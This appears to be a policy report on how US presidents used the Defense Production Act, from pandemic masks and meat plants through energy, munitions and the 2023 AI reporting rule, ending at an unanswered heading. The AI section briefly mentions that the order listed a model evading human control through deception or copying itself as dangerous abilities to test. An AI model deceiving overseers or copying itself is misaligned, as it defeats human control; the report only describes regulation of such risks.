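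The numbers support 3M's argument. The import plan provided for about 55 million masks a month, while 3M's US output was 35 million, and only part of that went abroad. A complete export ban would therefore have added fewer masks than the import plan, and it might have put the imports at risk. The president's threat may have made 3M offer more, but earlier that week the company had already secured China's approval to ship 10 million masks.

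How many masks the rated orders delivered is less clear. GAO found 12 rated contracts and orders, with five companies, for about 889 million respirators. A FEMA official told the auditors that 166.5 million of the respirators FEMA ordered had arrived by September 10, but HHS, which had placed the larger contracts, gave no delivery figures. FEMA's figure matches the one in 3M's import plan, and all of FEMA's rated respirator orders went to 3M, so these were probably the same masks. If so, the best-documented deliveries under the act came mainly from a factory in China and depended on the Chinese government's permission as well as the priority given to FEMA's orders.

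The date of the first rated contract is also uncertain. GAO's list dates HHS contracts with 3M and Honeywell to March 26 and 28, before the president's 3M memorandum. But HHS called its April 8 contract with General Motors the first rated contract of the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*. HHS may have signed the mask contracts in March and added the ratings later.

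The shortage continued after all of these orders. In early September FEMA had unfilled requests from states, localities and tribes for 2.7 million medical N95s, 15.8 million surgical masks and 149.3 million nitrile gloves. It did not expect the supply of N95s to catch up with demand until January 2021. N95 masks and medical gloves were still scarce on November 19, when GAO discussed its findings in *Using the Defense Production Act to Respond to COVID-19* (2020).

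New factory capacity eventually ended the N95 shortage. Between April 15 and May 8, 2020, the government made five awards worth $279 million to respirator makers. A year later, US output had risen from 46 million to 281 million respirators a month, and GAO credits four of the federal projects with just over 50 million of that. The companies' own investments presumably account for most of the rest, though large federal orders may have made those investments look safer.

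The United States had no comparable glove industry to build on. None of the rated contracts in GAO's 2020 list was for gloves, and a rating would have done little good because nearly all nitrile gloves came from abroad. The only glove project that year, a $22.4 million award in July, was to add 450 million gloves a year. FEMA's unfilled glove requests in September equaled a third of that annual increase. Agencies began ten more projects between May and September 2021, but did not expect to reach the full increase, about 1.5 billion gloves a month, until September 2024.

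FEMA also set up a voluntary agreement with manufacturers and distributors on August 17, 2020. It published its plan for protective equipment on December 8, almost nine months after the president first invoked the act. Officials said they could do this faster next time because they now had the contacts and knew the procedure.

### Hoarding and price gouging

Title I also bans hoarding, under section 102, by both individuals and companies. Once the government designates a material as scarce or threatened, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or stock up to resell it above prevailing market prices. President Trump gave the health secretary the government's powers under section 102 in *Executive Order 13910* (2020), signed on March 23, along with authority to demand information about how supplies moved around the country.

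By March 25, HHS had a list of protected goods that included N95s, portable ventilators, gowns, gloves, disinfectants and the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, according to the law firm Bricker's *COVID-19 Update*. On March 30, the FBI found a large private stock that included N95s and gloves. HHS used the act to order the owner to hand over the goods and paid their pre-pandemic value. The Department of Justice announced that about 192,000 N95s and 598,000 gloves from this stock were going to health workers in New York and New Jersey.

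Prosecutors brought the first criminal charge on April 24, against a Long Island shop owner. Postal inspectors had seized 23 pallets from him, including more than 100,000 face masks and 500,000 pairs of gloves. The case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a charge while the defendant meets set conditions. He agreed to donate equipment worth more than $450,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Long Island Man Agrees to Donate Personal Protective Equipment*. Within days of the first charge, federal agents arrested two more people, one of them an attorney, according to the department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Conspiring to Violate Defense Production Act*.

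The government went from an executive order to a seizure in a week, faster than it managed for anything it had to buy, because enforcement needed no supplier or factory. But seizures could not add much to the supply. The 192,000 N95s in the first one equal about four hours of 3M's US production. The threat of prosecution may have brought other stocks onto the market, but there is no measure of how much. The rule was also vague. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the act does not define a price "in excess of prevailing market prices", which was a problem in a month when market prices were rising everywhere.

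### Swabs

At a briefing on April 19, President Trump held up a test swab and said he would use the act to increase production. Peter Navarro, his trade adviser, said he meant Puritan Medical Products of Guilford, Maine, and that the Pentagon would use Title III, according to Good Morning America (2020). The contract followed about nine days later. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Details $75 Million Defense Production Act Title 3 Puritan Contract*, $75.5 million would pay for a second factory, with 150 new workers, and double Puritan's output from 20 million to 40 million swabs a month. Production was to start in May.

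This was very fast for Title III. The national emergency let the president waive the usual findings, and Congress had just supplied the money. Puritan could also move quickly because it already made swabs and needed only a building, machines and staff, while General Motors had to learn to make a new product.

A test also needs chemical reagents, tubes and a liquid to preserve the sample, and in September GAO still found constraints on all of these and on swabs. Agencies placed no ratings on contracts for diagnostic tests until July. Most of the later expansion relied on other laws. *Puritan Lands $147M DOD Contract to Expand COVID-19 Test Swab Production* (Nelson, 2021) describes an award almost twice the size of the first, made under a separate relief act to help reach a goal of 250 million swabs a month by February 2022. By September 2021, testing materials had become the largest category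 of federal investment in medical production, at about $1.8 billion.

### The meat plant order

In April 2020, outbreaks among workers cut production at several meat plants, and action by some states closed large plants completely. President Trump responded on April 28 with *Executive Order 13917* (2020), which said that closing a single large beef plant could remove more than 10 million servings a day from the food supply.

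In the order he found that meat and poultry met the act's scarcity test, and he delegated Title I powers over the food supply to the agriculture secretary, who already held most of them under the standing 2012 order. The secretary was to take "all appropriate action" to keep processors running in line with joint safety guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

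The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order on the Food Supply Chain and the Defense Production Act* (2020) concluded that, on a plain reading, the executive order did not order any plant to stay open, although the press widely took it that way. The secretary of agriculture could issue such orders under it, but chose to negotiate. On May 5 the Agriculture Department published letters directing plants to continue or resume work, but it did not say which power in the act it was using or whether the federal guidance overrode stricter state rules. The department reported no ratings to GAO, and the only allocation order was FEMA's, so it seems nobody ever issued a binding order to a meatpacker under the act.

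The companies already wanted to operate. The obstacles were health officials and sick or frightened workers, and priority ratings don't apply to either group. The Act exempts employment contracts from the priority power, and the executive order repeats that exemption, so the government could not use the power to send anyone back to the production line.

The order could still influence behavior. One expert told Roll Call, in *Trump order on meatpackers raises questions about its effect* (2020), that it might intimidate states that would otherwise have closed a plant. The order also gave companies some hope of protection from lawsuits. The president said it would remove a "legal roadblock", according to Law360's *Trump Keeps 'Critical' Meatpacking Plants Open* (2020). Under section 707 of the act, nobody is liable for harm that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order.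 Courts have not settled whether this covers injuries as well as broken contracts, and one appeals court refused to apply it to the cleanup of toxic waste from making Agent Orange, a military herbicide. A meatpacker would also have had to show which order it was complying with.

Critics said the administration protected output at the expense of workers. Enger (2025) argues in *Lest We Forget* that it put corporate profit ahead of worker safety, and cites ProPublica's reporting that the industry had drafted an executive order to keep plants open. In *The Executive Order on Meat and Poultry Processing Is Not Quite What It Seemed*, Emma Scott and Emily Broad Leib of Harvard's food law clinic wrote that the order promised less than people thought but still failed workers.

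Some states and members of Congress had asked for an order, and the one issued did tie continued operation to the safety guidance. But the guidance was not binding. OSHA said it did not expect to cite employers who followed it, and that it would consider joining lawsuits in support of companies that had tried in good faith to comply. It made a matching offer to workers whose employers had not. The critics are therefore right that the administration pushed harder to keep plants running than to protect workers. It is hard to tell how much the order contributed to infections, because it compelled so little that companies might have made the same decisions without it.

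### Vaccines, and what other products lost

Most of the public argument about the act was over by the summer of 2020, but the ratings continued. GAO's 2021 audit shows how their purpose changed:

| Ratings placed on | March to June 2020 | July to December 2020 | January to September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators, ventilators and similar supplies | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Vaccine supplies | 3 | 9 | 8 |
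| Vaccines and treatments | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Diagnostic tests | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 33 | 15 |

Vaccine supplies include syringes, vials and manufacturing equipment. The treatments were monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that attack the virus. Much of this work supported Operation Warp Speed, the joint HHS and Pentagon program to develop and deliver vaccines.

In December 2020 President Trump said he would invoke the act if necessary to secure vaccine doses for Americans. Agencies had already been using it for vaccines for months, and by the end of September they had placed 15 ratings on vaccines, treatments and their supplies. Six vaccine manufacturing contracts eventually carried ratings. The manufacturers told GAO that the ratings helped keep their supplies steady.

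President Biden took office promising fuller use of the act. In January 2021 he ordered an immediate assessment of medical supplies and of US industry's ability to make them, and a long-term production strategy by July. In March he announced that Merck, which had given up on its own COVID-19 vaccines, would help make Johnson & Johnson's, and that the government would use the act to help equip two Merck plants. Like General Motors in its work with Ventec, Merck had spare capacity and was willing to help, and the act helped it get ready faster.

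The number of ratings fell under President Biden, although he talked about the act more often than President Trump did. About four-fifths of the 73 ratings that GAO counted date from 2020, when Trump was president. Biden had far more money, because Congress appropriated $10 billion in March 2021 for using the act on medical supplies, but the worst shortages of protective equipment had eased and vaccine makers already had their ratings.

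Ratings for vaccines affected the supply of other products. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced that supply of its drug for thyroid eye disease would be disrupted because its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had to put government vaccine orders first. Horizon's patients faced an interruption in treatment, and patients affected by a rating have no say in it. One COVID-19 vaccine manufacturer warned GAO that ratings could also limit supplies of other lifesaving medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine, but did not report a shortage.

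Companies with ratings also competed with one another for materials. In the spring of 2020, more than ten of them were trying to buy meltblown fabric, the filter material in both N95s and ventilators. Ratings gave little advantage when every customer had one, so HHS officials helped the companies find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric.

Agencies had begun meeting that spring to look for such conflicts before approving ratings. They discussed whether giving hospitals priority for liquid oxygen would leave too little for water treatment plants and space launches. They also met about a shortage of resin, which is used in syringes and fire hoses, after storms cut production in Texas and Louisiana. HHS later gave its staff a template for estimating how a proposed rating would affect other customers.

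### Where the money went

GAO's first audit, covering March to September 2020, found 43 contracts and agreements worth about $3.9 billion. Of these, 25 were rated purchases worth nearly $3.3 billion, and 18 were projects to expand production, worth $637 million. The government spent about five times as much on rated purchases, which take priority over other orders, as on expanding production. By September 2021 the total had passed 100, including 73 ratings, 60 production projects worth $3.1 billion and FEMA's voluntary agreement.

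Those totals include what GAO calls "similar actions", meaning production projects with the same aim under other laws. Of the 60 projects, 54 were of this kind, and only six, worth about $200 million, used Title III. Without the 54, the government used the act about 80 times.

Title III played such a small part mainly because of a decision at the Pentagon. The CARES Act, the main relief law of March 2020, gave the Defense Department $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act to deal with COVID-19. On April 20 the department said that $750 million would go to health resources and $250 million to the defense industry. It then largely reversed the proportions, as the Congressional Research Service recorded that summer:

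| Use of the $1 billion | Plan on April 20, 2020 | Plan reported by GAO in November |
|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies | $750 million | $213 million |
| Defense contractors | $250 million | $687 million |
| Loans | – | $100 million |

Three respirator makers and Puritan received about $208 million in the spring, nearly all of the medical share. The money for industry went mainly to struggling companies in aviation, shipbuilding, space and microelectronics. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act (DPA)* lists $135 million in June for textile, aviation and shipbuilding firms.

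The department could point out that the law covered the effects of COVID-19 broadly, that a supplier's bankruptcy could hold up weapons for years, and that HHS had its own $1.3 billion for expanding medical production. A shortage of money also does not explain the slow progress, because by the end of September agencies had awarded only about 40 percent of the $1.5 billion they planned to spend on medical projects.

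But the Pentagon's money was ready to use in April, when transferring funds from HHS was causing delays. Another half-billion dollars for masks, gloves or test materials that month might have opened new production lines sooner, if officials had found enough companies able to use it. According to congressional offices, some defense officials considered the appropriation theirs to spend as they chose, although the fund that held the money is meant to serve the whole government.

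Congress could not easily track agencies' use of the act as it happened. Agencies had no legal duty to report it, and the federal procurement database had no field for a priority rating. By the end of September 2020, the database held more than 72,000 contract actions related to COVID-19, but only 4 of the 25 rated purchases were marked as rated. GAO had to assemble its list from press announcements and then ask the agencies for the contracts. The White House budget office set up a central page for recording pandemic ratings in July 2021, after agencies had placed most of them.

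## Infant formula, energy, minerals and munitions from 2022 to 2026

After the pandemic, presidents used the act for goods including baby formula, heat pumps, scrap magnets and missiles. The formula shortage most resembled the emergencies of 2020 because parents could not find a product their children needed, and the government used priority ratings to help manufacturers get ingredients. In most of the later cases, the government offered companies money, often to address shortages that officials expected to last for years.

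### Infant formula

Abbott Nutrition sold about 40 percent of US infant formula. On February 17, 2022, it recalled several powdered products and closed its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after reports of bacterial infections in babies. US factories made nearly all of the country's formula, and the other plants could not quickly replace the lost production. President Biden invoked the act on May 18, 90 days after the recall. President Trump had taken just over half as long in 2020 after the public health emergency began.

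President Biden gave the health secretary Title I powers over formula ingredients. On May 22, HHS announced its first two authorizations. Abbott could put priority ratings on its orders for ingredients such as sugar and corn syrup. Reckitt, the maker of Enfamil, could do the same for filters and other single-use supplies needed to make certain oils for formula. The companies used the government's priority to make formula for sale to parents, whereas the ventilator contracts were government purchases.

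The government used the act to command suppliers during the acute infant formula shortage. But the ratings probably did little to end the shortage, because its main cause was the closure of Abbott's Sturgis plant over contamination. To reopen it, Abbott needed an agreement with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which a rating could not provide. Abbott restarted the plant on June 4, stopped in mid-June when a storm flooded it, and resumed on July 1. The ratings may have helped Reckitt more, since it was already trying to run its plants at full capacity.

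Imports supplied formula that US plants were not making. The FDA relaxed its import rules on May 16, and the first military flight of foreign formula landed on May 22 with about 78,000 pounds. The airlift did not depend on the Defense Production Act. It was small compared with national demand, but its effect is easier to see than that of the act's ratings, which only moved ingredients from one buyer to another. Opening the market to imports in March would probably have helped more than invoking the act then.

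### Clean energy in 2022

By the time of the formula shortage, the Biden administration had begun using Title III for energy. On March 31, 2022, President Biden determined that lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and manganese for large batteries were essential to national defense. On June 6 he made five more determinations, covering solar panel parts, grid equipment such as transformers, heat pumps, insulation, and equipment for making and using hydrogen fuel. Heat pumps use electricity to move heat from outside into a building, and can replace gas furnaces.

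The administration linked these steps to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to dependence on foreign suppliers. Some buyers faced shortages. Utilities were waiting a year or more for transformers, and a trade investigation had disrupted solar imports, a problem President Biden addressed the same day by suspending new tariffs. There was no comparable emergency in heat pumps, and the concern with battery minerals was mostly future demand and China's share of processing.

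The determinations came before most of the money. The Congressional Research Service lists $600 million for the act in a May 2022 law on aid to Ukraine and $500 million in that August's Inflation Reduction Act. The Ukraine money also had to cover missile production. Comparing the announcements with later spending gives very different results:

- **Battery minerals.** Half of the August money went to the Defense Department, largely for minerals. Its awards in 2023 included $90 million toward reopening a lithium mine in North Carolina and $37.5 million for a study of a graphite deposit in Alaska. These were early steps toward production, and neither could supply a battery factory that year.
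- **Heat pumps.** The Energy Department received the other $250 million and announced its first awards in November 2023, 17 months after the determination.
- **Solar parts and grid equipment.** GAO found that the Energy Department made $250 million of Title III investments through fiscal year 2024, which matches the heat pump budget. Solar parts and grid equipment therefore apparently got nothing from the department under the act. Solar manufacturers did get large tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act.

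Judging by the shortages, transformers had the strongest case for urgent help, but the money went to heat pumps. One explanation is that Congress provided much less money than the administration wanted, and officials chose to concentrate it on one program.

The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress opposed using the act for clean energy. They had a reasonable point that a household heat pump is only distantly related to military supply. However, the act's statement of policy supports adding renewable energy to the supplies available for national defense, as Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* This gave President Biden a good legal argument for solar power, but it does not show that paying for heat pumps was the best use of a limited fund.

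### Minerals under the second Trump administration

President Trump continued the focus on minerals and broadened it with an order on March 20, 2025. The order covered uranium, copper, potash and gold as well as the minerals on the government's critical list, and it used Title III to support mining and processing. The immediate problem was dependence on imports more than low stockpiles. It became more urgent two weeks after the order, when China restricted exports of several rare earths, which manufacturers use in strong magnets for cars and weapons.

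In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which runs a rare earth mine in California, and to guarantee a minimum price for some of its output. The deal still paid a willing company, but it also made the government a part owner and exposed it to the risk that prices would fall. For fiscal year 2027, the department requested another $6.4 billion under the act for strategic and critical materials, according to the Congressional Research Service.

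On July 30, a year after the MP Materials deal, the president signed the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026). In it, he found that "recoverable" critical minerals met the scarcity test for controlling the civilian market. The term covers old magnets, metal shavings, other scrap, and black mass, the powder that recyclers get by shredding used batteries. It excludes copper scrap, which an earlier proclamation already covered. The commerce secretary can add other minerals to the list.

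The July determination was meant to keep this material in the country. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as authority for export restrictions. The closest precedent is FEMA's export order on respirators in April 2020. The determination did not stop any shipments by itself, because the Commerce Department still had to decide which exports to restrict and how. Restrictions could also leave recyclers without buyers for any material that US plants could not process.

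### Munitions

On February 13, 2026, about two weeks before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump waived most of the Title III conditions for a long list of military supply chains. The White House's *Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements Pursuant to Section 303* (2026) covers items as varied as shipbuilding, nuclear warheads, body armor and training programs. The waiver spared the Defense Department the slow process of getting a separate determination for each item.

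On June 11, more than three months into the war, the president turned to voluntary agreements among manufacturers. In the White House's *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026), he found that limited capacity, fragile supply chains and long waits for parts might impair the supply of munitions and missiles, and he authorized the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, to set up the agreements. These could let competing manufacturers discuss shared bottlenecks, such as a component that several missile programs buy from the same supplier.

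This relied on coordination rather than compulsion or payment. The president described problems that had built up over years and did not mention Iran or say which munitions were running short, though the war presumably made the problems harder to ignore. Forming an agreement takes time, as FEMA found with medical suppliers in 2020. Missile makers could benefit from planning together, but large increases in output would still require factories, workers and long-term orders. The department's 2027 request included $5.6 billion under the act for missile and munitions production.

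### The energy determinations of April 2026

President Trump signed five energy determinations on April 20, 2026. Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026) lists their subjects as coal and steady power generation, large-scale energy infrastructure, grid equipment, petroleum, and natural gas. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* (2026) explains that the determinations did not directly require companies to do anything. They were meant to make payments possible.

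Congress had already provided $1 billion for the act in July 2025, and a White House official said the Energy Department needed the determinations to spend it, according to Axios' *Trump invokes Cold War law in move to boost energy supply* (2026). The trade magazine ENR, in *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment Energy Project Bottlenecks*, contrasted the lack of named projects and budgets with President Biden's $250 million heat pump program. That comparison somewhat favors the earlier program, because President Biden had no heat pump money when he signed his determination. President Trump had the $1 billion but had not yet said how he would divide it.

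The state of supply differed between the five subjects. Fuel prices were high because of the Iran war. In his determination on grid equipment, the president called US capacity to make and deploy it "dangerously limited", citing foreign competition and long production times. President Biden had identified much the same problem in 2022. The case for coal was mostly about keeping existing plants running in the future.

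All five relied on the national energy emergency that President Trump had declared in January 2025. In the texts on coal, grid equipment, petroleum and large-scale infrastructure, he made the findings that Title III requires but also waived the requirements. The waiver lifted the $50 million limit and let the department plan programs several times that size without going back to Congress.

The administration also tried compulsion in the energy sector. In March 2026, according to Oil & Gas Watch, it cited the act to restart a California oil pipeline that had caused a large spill near Santa Barbara in 2015, arguing that the act let the president override state law. The Agriculture Department had left a similar question open in its letters to meat plants in 2020. The pipeline restart is a better example of compulsion than any of the April determinations, and officials could cite rising world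 fuel prices as a reason for urgency.

### Data centers, chips and power for AI

The coal determination does name artificial intelligence as one source of demand for electricity. In the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), the president found that without enough coal power the country would lack stable electricity for defense installations, industrial expansion and "emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". The determination covers mines, rail and barge transport, terminals, fuel stockpiles and work to extend the lives of power plants, but does not mention data centers.

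The White House texts on grid equipment, petroleum and large-scale infrastructure don't mention AI or data centers, but some of the categories they cover could help data centers indirectly. A new transformer or transmission line can supply a data center or a factory, and the infrastructure determination is broad enough to include preparing sites and obtaining permits for large energy projects. ENR reported that utilities cited rapid growth in demand from data centers, and Energy Connects' *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects* linked that growth to political concern about household bills.

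The February waiver covers chips under "electronics for defense systems, including microelectronics". President Biden had made a narrower determination on printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging in March 2023. Neither set up a program for AI or was aimed at the processors that companies use to train AI models, although government funding for packaging or other parts of chip production could also meet some of the AI industry's needs.

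### Which energy projects got money

By October 22, 2026, the Energy Department had announced plans for up to $742 million of the $1 billion. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported all the amounts below except the refinery money, which the department announced on October 22.

| Recipient or purpose | Maximum amount |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
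| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| Appalachian Power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| Constitution Pipeline, for gas from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Refineries, with recipients still to be chosen | $150 million |

These were maximum amounts, so less may have reached the projects. Appalachian Power said it expected $40 million for 14 miles of lines around Lynchburg, Virginia. Even so, coal was clearly the main priority, with two-thirds of the total.

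Roll Call wrote that the act had become "a piggy bank of sorts", including for projects that Republican politicians favored. Two Republican representatives seeking reelection in the November 3 midterms attended project announcements in October. John McGuire attended the one in Lynchburg, and a few days later, on October 19, Mike Lawler, who was in a close race, attended the one for the Constitution Pipeline. Vice President JD Vance promised to expand a Delek refinery in Tyler, Texas, while campaigning there for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in a competitive Senate race.

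The administration said the projects would improve energy security and reduce costs. Vance said more fuel from the Tyler refinery would help drivers and the military. Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the coal awards as support for power generation, supply chains and exports. High fuel prices and rising electricity demand that year give this argument some support. The Lynchburg project alone should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity. The administration had supported the Constitution Pipeline as part of its wider energy plans.

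The record does not prove that officials chose projects to win votes. Most of the money went to coal, which the administration had long favored, and one of the two coal awards was for a terminal in Oakland, a heavily Democratic city. Politicians also normally attend announcements of money for their districts. The timing of the October announcements is harder to dismiss, particularly because Vance named the Tyler refinery as a beneficiary the week before the Energy Department said it was still selecting refineries.

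The law gave the public little basis for checking how officials chose which projects to fund. Roll Call reported that Republicans wrote the $1 billion appropriation without detailed instructions because of the budget rules they were using to pass it. The determinations cover most of the energy industry, and the waivers removed the usual test of whether federal support was the most practical solution. Officials could therefore legally justify funding most energy projects without showing why one deserved money more than another.

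The Constitution Pipeline shows why such a test would be useful. New York officials have opposed the 125-mile project, which had been stalled for years. The award comes to about $340,000 a mile, only a small part of the cost of building a pipeline. It may help the developers prepare for construction, but it looks poorly matched to the main obstacle, which is the state's opposition.

### The petroleum memorandum of October 2026

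On October 22, President Trump signed another petroleum determination, addressed to the secretary of war instead of the energy secretary, who had received the April one. He cited limited financing, long waits for equipment, and permitting and supply problems, almost the same reasons as in April. EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Secretary of War to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported that the new determination took precedence over earlier directives where they conflicted. It contained no project list, spending total or estimate of how much capacity the country lacked.

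The same day, the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries and fuel storage and transport. It cited the April determination as its authority, so it did not need the new memorandum for this program. The new memorandum may have let the Defense Department fund petroleum projects itself, though the president did not say where the money would come from.

Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026) reported that the Iran war had restricted energy shipments worldwide and that Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries had worsened fuel shortages. Crude oil and diesel prices had risen sharply since February. The United States was still the world's largest crude producer, averaging about 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, but this output did not protect drivers from world prices.

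The Energy Department expected the funding to increase refining output by "millions of gallons per day" and lower prices. Experts doubted that it would, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). The scale supports their doubts, since five million extra gallons a day would equal less than 1 percent of US crude production by volume, and the world fuel market is several times larger. Refiners could also export some of the additional fuel if foreign buyers paid more.

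The money could also do very little about the prices drivers were paying that autumn. The department had not chosen any recipients by October 22, and companies would then have to order equipment, get permits and do the work. A quick repair at an idle unit might add fuel within months, but a large expansion would take much longer. The money could still make a future shortage less severe.

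## Reporting by AI developers from 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Biden used the act to get information from AI developers, whereas in most of the earlier cases the government wanted companies to produce more. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, told the Commerce Department to require companies to report their largest AI models and computing clusters. The government did not buy anything from these companies or tell them what to build. The requirement lasted less than 15 months, during which Commerce sent out one survey and proposed one rule.

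### What companies had to report

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. These companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
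- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model responds), and how the company protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives

Weights matter because anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order did not expressly require companies to run these tests, and nobody needed permission to train or release a model.

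The reporting duty for computing clusters was broader, applying to any company, other organization or individual that acquired, built or possessed a large enough cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. A cloud provider could therefore have to report even if it never trained a model of its own.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Such tasks include helping non-experts make chemical weapons and evading human control through deception. A company cannot be sure before training whether its model will meet this definition, but it can calculate how much computing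 power it plans to use, so the order relied on numerical thresholds for computing power.

Like President Trump's 2020 order on General Motors, section 4.2 instructed a cabinet secretary, so companies had nothing to answer until the Commerce Department sent them a request.

Another part of the section covered foreign customers who rent US computing power to train large models. President Biden based that part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. He declared no emergency for the reports under the Defense Production Act because that act did not require one.

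### The thresholds

The order's thresholds applied until Commerce set new ones. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered any computing cluster in one data center with machines linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

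The time needed for 10^26 operations depends on how many chips a company has and how fast they run in practice. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. That rate is about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading training chip when President Biden signed the order.

- The whole cluster performs 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second.
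- Reaching 10^26 takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

With 100,000 chips, the same training takes 29 days. A biological model could reach its lower reporting threshold in the same time on 100 chips, which a small company or well-funded university laboratory could rent.

The cluster threshold was high by comparison. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* quotes Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100, which would put the threshold at about 50,500 chips. But that figure applies only with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some calculations involving zeros. Without sparsity, a cluster would need about 101,000 chips to reach the threshold. Either way, a company could spend most of a year training a reportable model on a 10,000-chip cluster that it did not have to report.

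The administration intended the limit of 10^26 operations to exclude every model that existed in 2023, but an official cited by Morrison Foerster said it would probably capture the next generation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/318 of the limit. Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, puts the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above 10^25. According to Epoch AI, the first model known to have passed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order.

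For almost the whole time the order was in force, the general threshold mattered because of what companies planned to train. In contrast, EvolutionaryScale, a US start-up, had already passed the biological threshold when it announced its protein model ESM3 in June 2024. ESM3 used about 10^24 operations, ten times the limit, but it may not have met the order's definition, which required training on "broad data", because it learned only from proteins. Morrison Foerster assumed that any model above a threshold would automatically fit the definition, but this is doubtful for biological models.

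By 2026, leading developers routinely trained models with more than 10^26 operations, though most companies still could not afford to. Epoch AI's data from July 2026 list Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. Developers often keep these figures secret, so some newer models probably used more. Epoch has projected about 30 models above 10^26 by early 2027.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as chips get cheaper and clusters grow. The European Union set its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10^25. Epoch has counted 33 disclosed models at or above that level, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. President Biden's order required Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, which would have let the department limit reporting to a small number of companies. Morrison Foerster expected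 some developers to keep their models just below the threshold, as Nvidia had done when it designed chips to fall below US export limits.

### The information power and the 2011 survey

The legal basis for the reports was section 705 in Title VII, which Commerce also uses for its industrial base surveys. The section specifically covers gathering information for studies of whether US industry can support national defense. President Obama had delegated this power to Commerce in a 2012 order, and Commerce passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls.

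Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules require a company that receives a survey to answer it completely and on time, even if it has a confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier. BIS may exempt some companies, such as those in business for less than a year. If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. The act sets the same criminal penalties for willfully refusing to answer and for willfully disclosing a company's confidential answers without authorization.

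The closest precedent is a survey of telecommunications companies in April 2011. The Washington Examiner's *Obama invokes Cold-War law to unmask Chinese telecom spyware* reported that Commerce required companies including AT&T and Verizon to describe in detail the foreign-made hardware and software on their networks. Commerce also asked about security incidents, such as the discovery of "unauthorized electronic hardware" or equipment that could copy or redirect data. The government was looking for Chinese spying, and Commerce planned to share the results with the Defense Department.

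Fierce Network's *Commerce Department probed carriers over Chinese equipment security concerns* describes a June 8 letter in which the companies' trade groups complained that they did not know how the government would use and share the data. The groups said the use of the Defense Production Act added to their worry, because companies had traditionally given the government such information voluntarily.

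The 2011 survey shows that Commerce had used section 705 to examine security in a mostly civilian industry when there was no shortage to fix and the government was not buying anything. It is weaker support for regular reporting, because the telecommunications companies had to describe existing equipment and past incidents, while AI developers would have to keep reporting on their plans.

Commerce had already studied the AI industry under the act in 1994, as Bullock (2024) notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. He also writes that the power made some presidents uncomfortable. When President George H. W. Bush signed an extension of the act in 1992, he said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

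### Was it legal?

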